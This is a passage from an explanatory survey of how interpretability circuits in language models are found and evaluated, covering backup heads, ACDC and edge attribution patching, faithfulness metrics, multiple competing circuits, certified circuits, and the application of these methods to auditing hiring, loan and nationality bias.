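The set $K$ matters because of redundancy. In a circuit that contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one part of $C_1$ changes nothing, so that part looks useless. If the researcher removes $C_2$ first, the same part becomes essential.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads mainly responsible for writing the answer, the score fell by only 5%. Other late-layer heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead. Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

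For comparison, a simpler circuit without the backups and the negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is at least as good. But it clearly failed the completeness test, because the full model still performed well after losing the name movers and the simpler circuit did not.

The full circuit passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. It failed when they searched step by step for the most damaging set, with a difference of up to 3.09 out of a possible 3.56 or so. The circuit is therefore also incomplete, in ways they could not explain because the damaging sets mixed heads from several groups. It did better on minimality, as every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's total for some choice of $K$, although many barely exceeded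 that.

Backup heads can make bias harder to find and remove. Suppose an auditor finds three heads that carry a signal from an applicant's name to a hiring model's decision, and that these heads alone reproduce 90% of the gap between two groups. Deleting them might still leave nearly all of the gap, because other heads start to carry the signal. The auditor would then be wrong to take the high faithfulness score as proof that the repair worked, or to conclude from the remaining gap that the three heads had never mattered.

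The only way to find out is to ablate the circuit in the full model and measure the remaining bias. The usual faithfulness test does not do this. Backups could also partly explain why this model still chose the stereotyped pronoun in 81% of cases after ten of its gender heads were retrained, though the retraining may have been too weak.

### Automated searches

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper, introduced ACDC, which automates the patching:

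1. Draw the model as a graph of heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.
2. Start at the output and move backwards through the components.
3. For each edge into the current component, replace the clean signal with the corrupted one and measure how much the model's predictions change, usually by KL divergence.
4. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
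5. When every component has had its turn, the remaining edges are the circuit.

The threshold sets the size of the circuit, and the search runs the model once per edge. The 2023 paper reports that ACDC recovers most of the circuits researchers had found by hand, and that it found an outline of a circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, states that ACDC recovers complete circuits, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

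Backups also cause problems for this search. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tests because the output doesn't change. The second edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it, and the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of runs with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, let $x_u$ be the signal that $u$ sends on the clean input and $x'_u$ the signal it sends on the corrupted one. With $m$ for the score, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula as

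$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

The gradient on the right is the rate at which the score changes as the input to $v$ changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the two signals estimates the effect of patching the edge. A single forward and backward pass gives the estimate for every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

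The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate, which is often false. Suppose the score rises by one point as a signal grows from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and that the signal is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge would lower the score by one point, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates that patching it has no effect.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) corrects this by averaging the slope over $n$ steps between the corrupted and the clean signal:

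$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{x_v = x'_v + \frac{k}{n}(x_v - x'_v)}$$

In the example, five steps measure the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2, and multiplying by the difference of 3 gives an estimate of 0.6. With a hundred steps, the estimate is 0.99. EAP-IG has two main versions. EAP-IG-inputs applies the steps to the model's input, and EAP-IG-activations applies them to the signals in each layer, which takes more compute.

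### How the searches compare

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, ranks search methods across several tasks and models. Since a method can produce circuits of any size, they compute the faithfulness $f$ of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and measure how far the resulting curve lies from a perfect score:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges, and 0 is the best result. A second measure scores methods on how well they find the components that help the model do the task. The table gives CMD for the name task in three models and for two kinds of multiple-choice question in Llama-3.1 8B. The colour questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the science questions come from the harder part of a school-level test.

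| Search method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Colour questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP, average signals | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, corrupted signals | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
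| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall, but its lead is small. Its average CMD over all eleven combinations of task and model is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP with corrupted signals and 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. The comparison does not include ACDC. Patching each edge separately is too slow for the larger models and did surprisingly badly on Qwen.

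Accuracy depends more on the task than on which of the leading methods is used. On the name task in Llama, the best methods are almost perfect, but on the science questions the best score is 0.18. A prompt containing a whole job application is probably more like a science question than like a sentence about Mary and John, so bias researchers should not expect the accuracy these methods achieve on the name task.

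Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, so they could compare each method's edges with the real ones. They report the chance that a method ranks a real edge above a false one. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71, while patching each edge separately scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that this slower method had too few examples to work with, and that testing edges one at a time misses how they act together.

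In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without using corrupted inputs. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of the same prompt and look for directions that the paraphrases share, assuming that the shared part belongs to the task and the rest to the wording. On twelve tasks in two small models, they report results similar to or better than those of the EAP methods. This approach is attractive for bias research because replacing a name in a prompt changes more than the protected attribute.

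In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune GPT-2 small's graph for twelve behaviours, then applied it without further training to seven new ones, including choosing the right pronoun in "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". For this task, the program found a circuit of 628 edges, about 2% of the graph, that had a faithfulness of 0.997 and included all seven components earlier researchers had named. Ablating the circuit in the full model eliminated the behaviour, so no backup outside the 628 edges took over. A random set of edges of the same size recovered none of the behaviour. Choosing "he" for Dave is ordinary grammar, though, and the program does not match a dedicated search on circuit size or computation.

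### The score depends on the ablation

In Wang and colleagues' test, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. They changed three things:

- They ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, which raised the scores substantially.
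- They used signals from single corrupted sentences instead of averages, which lowered them.
- They ablated heads at every position in the sentence, instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses them, which also lowered them.

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges that act at particular positions, so the fairest test keeps those edges only at those positions and ablates all the other edges. In that test the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues also compared seven published studies, including Vig's work on gender, and found that no two used the same procedure.

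The order of averaging also affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores before computing the percentage. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. The percentages also vary widely between sentences. The middle half span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. This variation is a serious problem for an audit, because an applicant who asks why a model rejected them needs an explanation that holds for their own application.

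The correct circuit also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny model that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. They know exactly how it works because a compiler translated a short program into its weights. One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with one from another input changes nothing, so under this method the edge is not part of the circuit, but it is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information.

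An earlier comparison had defined the true circuit by replacing all other signals with zeros, while the search methods replaced them with signals from other inputs, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a circuit is only defined relative to a particular ablation. A claim to have found "the circuit" for racial bias in a hiring model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the signals outside the circuit.

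### Statistical tests and worst cases

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. They examined six circuits, two of which were compiled programs like Miller's. The other four came from published studies of trained models: the name circuit, a circuit for continuing repeated text, one for completing a range of years, and one for naming variables in code documentation. They applied three strict tests:

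- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the inputs, and the test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after ablating the circuit, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should do more damage than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

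The two compiled circuits passed all three tests. The repeated-text circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test. The name circuit and the year circuit failed all three. For bias, failing the independence test is the most worrying result because it means the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task after the circuit is removed.

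When Shi and colleagues tested minimality, they could remove about 20% of the name circuit's edges, and about half of the year circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the name circuit matters. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues removed other heads before checking whether the one under study made a difference, while Shi and colleagues removed edges from the intact circuit. A backup head is necessary under the first test but not the second. A circuit that includes its backups, as completeness requires, is therefore likely to fail Shi and colleagues' test.

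Shi and colleagues also ran a more lenient test, which compares a circuit with random ones. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Their measure of damage after removal was less reliable. When they used corrupted signals for the ablation, ablating the entire model did less harm on the name task than ablating the circuit alone. They conclude that damage after removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

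Averages can also hide sentences on which a circuit fails completely. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such cases by combining 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs into a million pairs for each of three circuits. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, where lower values mean a closer match. In the original pairing, the corrupted sentence keeps details such as the place and the object, while the free pairing allows any corrupted sentence to go with any clean one.

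| Circuit | Original pairing: mean | Original pairing: worst | Free pairing: mean | Free pairing: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Code documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The year circuit's top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases under the free pairing. The name circuit failed on ordinary-looking sentences. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The errors were largest for romantic objects such as "kiss" and "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

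In all ten of their worst cases under the free pairing, a man gives something to a woman, and all the names in the corrupted sentence are typically male. Four of the ten involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. Information about gender may reach the answer by routes outside the circuit, and replacing it with signals from all-male sentences may make a woman's name less likely. Ten cases that reuse several sentences are thin evidence, and the pattern disappears under the original pairing. Still, the three-step rule doesn't predict any effect of gender.

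Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate that such a check needs about 1,050 random inputs to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the error with 95% confidence. This allows a safety margin of half a percentage point. Khadka used twenty pairs of inputs for each behaviour, which is far too few to reveal rare failures.

### Replies, and evaluation in 2026

In the name circuit's defence, several of these tests are very demanding. Shi and colleagues describe their strict tests as idealised and stress that the published circuits are far from random. The free pairing changes the place and the object, which Wang and colleagues had deliberately kept fixed, although uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso answer that these details should be irrelevant if the proposed rule is right. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test.

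Mueller and colleagues come closest to answering Miller. They accept that the corrupted input largely defines the task, so MIB uses one fixed set of corrupted inputs for everyone. They also distinguish finding the components that help with a task from reproducing everything the model does, including its mistakes. Earlier studies had mixed up these two aims. The second is usually the relevant one for bias, since the behaviour under study is itself undesirable. Fixing the inputs makes search methods comparable, but it cannot show that the chosen inputs are the right ones. Someone studying race in loan decisions still has to decide what the corrupted application should look like and defend that choice.

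Toolkits have begun to report several measures instead of one. Seth and colleagues built theirs around six checks because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods. They recommend EAP-IG as the default search and also include two methods that need no corrupted inputs. Researchers now also routinely test whether different circuits explain the same behaviour equally well and whether removing a circuit damages unrelated abilities.

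The name circuit is becoming less useful as a test because AI systems have been trained on text about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and lists individual heads by number, but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. An AI agent that "rediscovers" this circuit may simply be recalling it from training. Circuits for bias in current models usually have no published answer to compare them with, so the case for them rests entirely on tests like these.

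## Several circuits for one behaviour

Several different circuits for the same behaviour can pass every test of faithfulness equally well. On the name task this is mostly a technical nuisance, since all the circuits output the same name. It is more serious for a biased decision, because two equally faithful circuits can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model used an applicant's race.

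### Every explanation of a tiny network

Language models have too many possible circuits to check one by one, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that learns XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit with everything else deleted and kept those that made no errors. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, wherever its values fitted that gate. Starting from the algorithm, they wrote down formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that behave like the intermediate steps. To check a match, they replaced those neurons' values with their values from a run on another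 input and tested whether the output changed exactly as the formula predicts.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one network that reproduced XOR without error. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also tested two algorithms on this network, and both aligned with it perfectly. In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four aligned.

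Some of this variety is superficial. Two of the four formulas amount to "at least one, but not both" and "not both and not neither". These are logically equivalent, and the same neurons represent them with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas add a redundant step. But the location is ambiguous, because either of two neurons can represent "at least one".

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so these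 results from small networks do not establish how many competing explanations to expect in them.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict a system's behaviour and help people control it, and several explanations can do that. They liken such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations make the same predictions for every input, including untested ones.

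### A group marker and a postcode

A made-up network decides which loan applications to refuse. Unit A switches on if the application carries a marker of a protected group. Unit B switches on if the applicant lives in certain postcodes. The network refuses the loan (output 1) if either unit is on. An auditor tests two candidate circuits, one containing only A and one containing only B, by setting the excluded unit to zero in each test.

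| A (group) | B (postcode) | Full network | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose everyone with the marker in the test data lives in those postcodes, and nobody else does. Only the top two rows occur, and both circuits are perfectly faithful. An auditor who finds A will conclude that the network refuses people because of their group, which points to disparate treatment. An auditor who finds B will conclude that the network does not use group and applies a neutral rule about postcodes, which at most raises a question of disparate impact.

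The bottom two rows show that either cue is enough for a refusal, so each circuit explains only part of the behaviour. Circuit B alone misses the refusal of a group member from an unlisted postcode, and circuit A alone misses the refusal of a non-member from a listed one.

A larger sample wouldn't necessarily reveal this. If 2% of applicants fall in the bottom two rows, half in each, each circuit still matches the network for 99% of applicants. The auditor has to look for the unusual applicants or construct them. A paired audit has the same problem. Removing the group marker from someone in a listed postcode changes nothing, because B still triggers the refusal, so the audit finds an effect of group only among people who live elsewhere.

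Patching can sometimes reveal the problem without new applicants. An auditor can start with an applicant who has neither cue, whom the network approves, and replace all signals outside circuit A with those from an applicant who has both. This turns unit B on, and the network refuses. Circuit A therefore fails this test completely, although it works perfectly when the auditor starts with the refused applicant and fills in signals from the approved one.

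It also helps to test what the rest of the network can do without the circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, describes several circuits that tied on the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency. One set of nodes did better than the others only on this additional test, and versions of that set with different edges still tied. In the loan example, the network without A still handles every applicant in the test data correctly, so A cannot be the whole explanation.

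### Rivals in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the name task in GPT-2. They ran an automated search, then ran it again with a penalty for every edge it reused. The two resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one in 100% of sentences. As they collected more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

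Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are alternative mechanisms in normal use, unlike the backups Wang and colleagues found, which act only after damage. Their own figures leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though the rest still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are vital, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off, which never happens in ordinary use.

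Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested smaller sets of components more thoroughly. The questions take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on a simpler question, who the main character is, into the run on the two-step question. The models usually changed their answer to "Simba", but never did so when Yavuz copied 12 random neurons instead.

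Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13). This comparison is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. If the pattern also holds for decisions about people, it is a problem for audits, because a name is most likely to change the decision for a borderline applicant, where the model is unsure.

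Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how zero ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values are nearly the same for every question. An auditor who used only zero ablation could mistake neurons like these for the place where a model represents race.

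### 75 circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits that differ also compute different things, using a copying task. A model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. Makou and colleagues varied how common the words are in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They drew three sets of words for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

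The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges, and in all five, circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands.

The edges that ACDC selected for only one band also helped on the others. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. The common edges alone recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Together, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller experiment on subject-verb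 agreement gave much the same result.

Finding no difference means little unless the method can detect one, so Makou and colleagues also built a task with two separate mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall from the table relied on MLP blocks.

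In these six models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared only 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore distinguish two mechanisms, at least in small models built for the purpose. Makou and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove it would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

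Given the study's results, a low overlap between the circuits for two groups of people is weak evidence that a model treats the groups by different rules. An auditor might find an overlap of 37% between a circuit extracted from applications with typically White names and one extracted from applications with typically Black names, but in the largest Pythia model, two searches on the same kind of input differ almost as much. A better test is to run each circuit on the other group's applications and see whether it still works.

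Makou and colleagues also found that scores depend on what counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any node in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. Doing this for the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. In the largest model, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%, so a badly incomplete circuit looked almost perfect. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite on the name circuit, where ablating single edges gave higher scores, so there is no standard correction.

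### Keeping what recurs

Makou and colleagues recommend treating each search as one sample from a class of equivalent circuits. They advise running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that most of them select. This takes a lot of computing power. Finding the 75 circuits for a simple copying task took about 736 GPU hours.

Repeating the search removes noise, but it doesn't reveal redundant routes, because ACDC deletes the first one it tests. In the loan example, ten searches in the same order could all return the same half of the explanation.

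The parts that recur may also be used for many other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent but not specific, since ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific but much less consistent. A core that appears in every circuit for biased hiring might therefore be the part of the model that processes job applications, in which case removing it would damage far more than the bias.

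### Certified circuits

Another response is to prove that a circuit matches the network over a whole range of inputs, instead of testing a sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and pass both to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output. The verifier certifies that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in the range, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph. Their search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit.

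They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled inputs. The table gives the average number of components per circuit and the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole range.

| Images | Ordinary search: size | Ordinary search: within tolerance | Certified search: size | Certified search: within tolerance | Certified search: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
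| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but the ordinary search took less than half a second. These results come from small image networks, and verifiers cannot yet handle a network the size of a modern language model.

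A certificate would rule out both A alone and B alone if it covered all four combinations of group and postcode, but not if it covered only small variations around real applicants, because those don't change anyone's group or postcode. The auditor still has to decide which combinations matter.

Even a proof for every possible input does not make a circuit unique. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network whose output always equals its second input, $x_2$. A single node that passes on $x_2$ is a perfect circuit. So is a pair of nodes, one of which passes on $x_1$ while the other computes the XOR of both inputs, because $x_1$ cancels out:

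$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

If $x_1$ were a group marker, one circuit would use it and the other would not, and no test input could distinguish them. This ambiguity is mostly harmless for a fairness audit, because changing the marker never changes the decision under either circuit. The loan example is different because A and B make different predictions about real people.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify a different property, which is that the circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change. They run a search on many random subsets of the examples. A component is in the circuit if nearly all the searches select it and out if nearly none do, and otherwise the method abstains. If each subset omits each example with probability $p$, and the required share of searches is $\tau$, these decisions hold with high confidence for any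 dataset within $r$ edits of the original, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5. On language tasks in GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. In the loan example, such a certificate could guarantee that the circuit stays the same after the auditor adds five group members from other postcodes, although their cases should change it.

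### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also try to build networks that are easier to explain. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Fewer connections should also allow fewer alternative circuits for the same behaviour.

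The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform the task when all other nodes are fixed at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits made the models much worse at the tasks.

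One circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the count and cause errors, and this turned out to be correct. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

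Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, so that the sparse model can stand in for the dense one. "Bridges" translate signals between the two. Without some such link, researchers cannot use sparse models to explain the models that companies already use.

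Readable circuits can also misrepresent the model. A researcher who repeated the work in 2026 on simple English stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. One test set a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence.

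The most telling case works like the loan example. In prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", to match the first name. The researcher searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's.

Of 100 searches, 77 found circuits that reached the target accuracy on the prompts used to find them. Many of these small, readable circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, attributing the pronoun to the wrong person. The full model got such prompts right 81% of the time, so it was not relying on the second name alone.

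This objection concerns the search method, not sparse training. The researcher also set the removed signals to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

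## Nationality and "us versus them" bias traced to connections

When a model continues "Afghan people are so" with "poor", the sentence is grammatical, and there is no correct answer to check a circuit against. Researchers looking for the connections behind such a continuation must first measure hostility to a nationality as a number, and their choice of measure affects which connections they find. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) did this for nationality and gender in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters. They searched for the connections with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each edge.

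### Putting a number on a continuation

The nationality prompts came in two forms, "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", each filled with 224 nationalities. For every prompt, Chandna and colleagues took the model's ten most likely next words, attached each word to the prompt, and had a separate sentiment classifier label the result positive or negative. With $P_{\text{pos}}$ and $P_{\text{neg}}$ for the total probability of the positive and negative words, and $m$ for the number of prompts, their two bias metrics are

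$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(P_{\text{pos}}^{(i)} - P_{\text{neg}}^{(i)}\right) \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_{\text{pos}}^{(i)}$$

The gender experiments used 320 professions in sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", and counted male and female words instead of positive and negative ones.

The experiments used two kinds of corrupted input. One replaced the nationality with the meaningless string "abc". The other replaced it with "Emirati", because the models had shown no leaning either way about Emiratis. Most of the later experiments used $L_2$ and the "Emirati" version.

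Neither metric compares one nationality with another. $L_2$ is high whenever a model tends to continue with positive words, whichever nationality the sentence is about. Llama-2 leaned positive for 216 of the 224 nationalities and negative for the other eight, so a circuit extracted from the 216 may do little more than produce positive adjectives. Unfairness would appear as a difference between nationalities, and averaging the metric over nationalities hides that difference.

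The sentiment classifier is also biased. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, shows that it rates a sentence saying a film was shot in France 0.89 positive, but the same sentence about Afghanistan only 0.08. Chandna and colleagues gave the classifier whole sentences, including the nationality, so some of the negativity they attribute to the language models may come from the classifier. The country probably affects the score less than a strong adjective does, but it might outweigh a mild one.

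### Is 40% of the edges a small part?

Chandna and colleagues tested whether the bias is concentrated in a few places by ablating edges in order of their EAP score and measuring the drop in $L_2$. They had to ablate up to 40% of the top edges to lower the metric by more than 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. They conclude that a few edges encode the bias.

If these percentages refer to all the edges in the graph, "a few" means about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 small, 486,000 in GPT-2 large and 637,000 in Llama-2. By comparison, the reinforcement-learning search described earlier needed 628 edges for GPT-2 small's choice of pronoun. The scores are unevenly spread, since a 90% drop would require ablating 90% of the edges if all contributed equally. But nearly half of the network is not localised enough to help an auditor. If the percentages refer to a shortlist of high-scoring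 edges, the numbers could be small enough for a circuit, but the size of the shortlist would have to be reported with the claim.

A 90% drop is also larger than removing bias would produce. An unbiased model would divide its probability about equally between positive and negative words, as the models did for Emiratis, so its $L_2$ should be near one half. A value near zero means the model hardly predicts positive words any more. Ablating 40% of a network's edges could cause this by damaging the model generally, and there was no comparison with randomly chosen edges to rule this out.

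The location of the edges is no more precise. In Llama-2, the important edges were concentrated in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of the 32 layers. Chandna and colleagues also list the three highest-scoring edges for 20 combinations of model, prompt and direction of bias. In 16 of these lists, the top edge runs from the last MLP block to the output, and in the other four it runs from the input to the first MLP block. Any prediction the model makes passes through both of these edges.

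### Two more words, a different circuit

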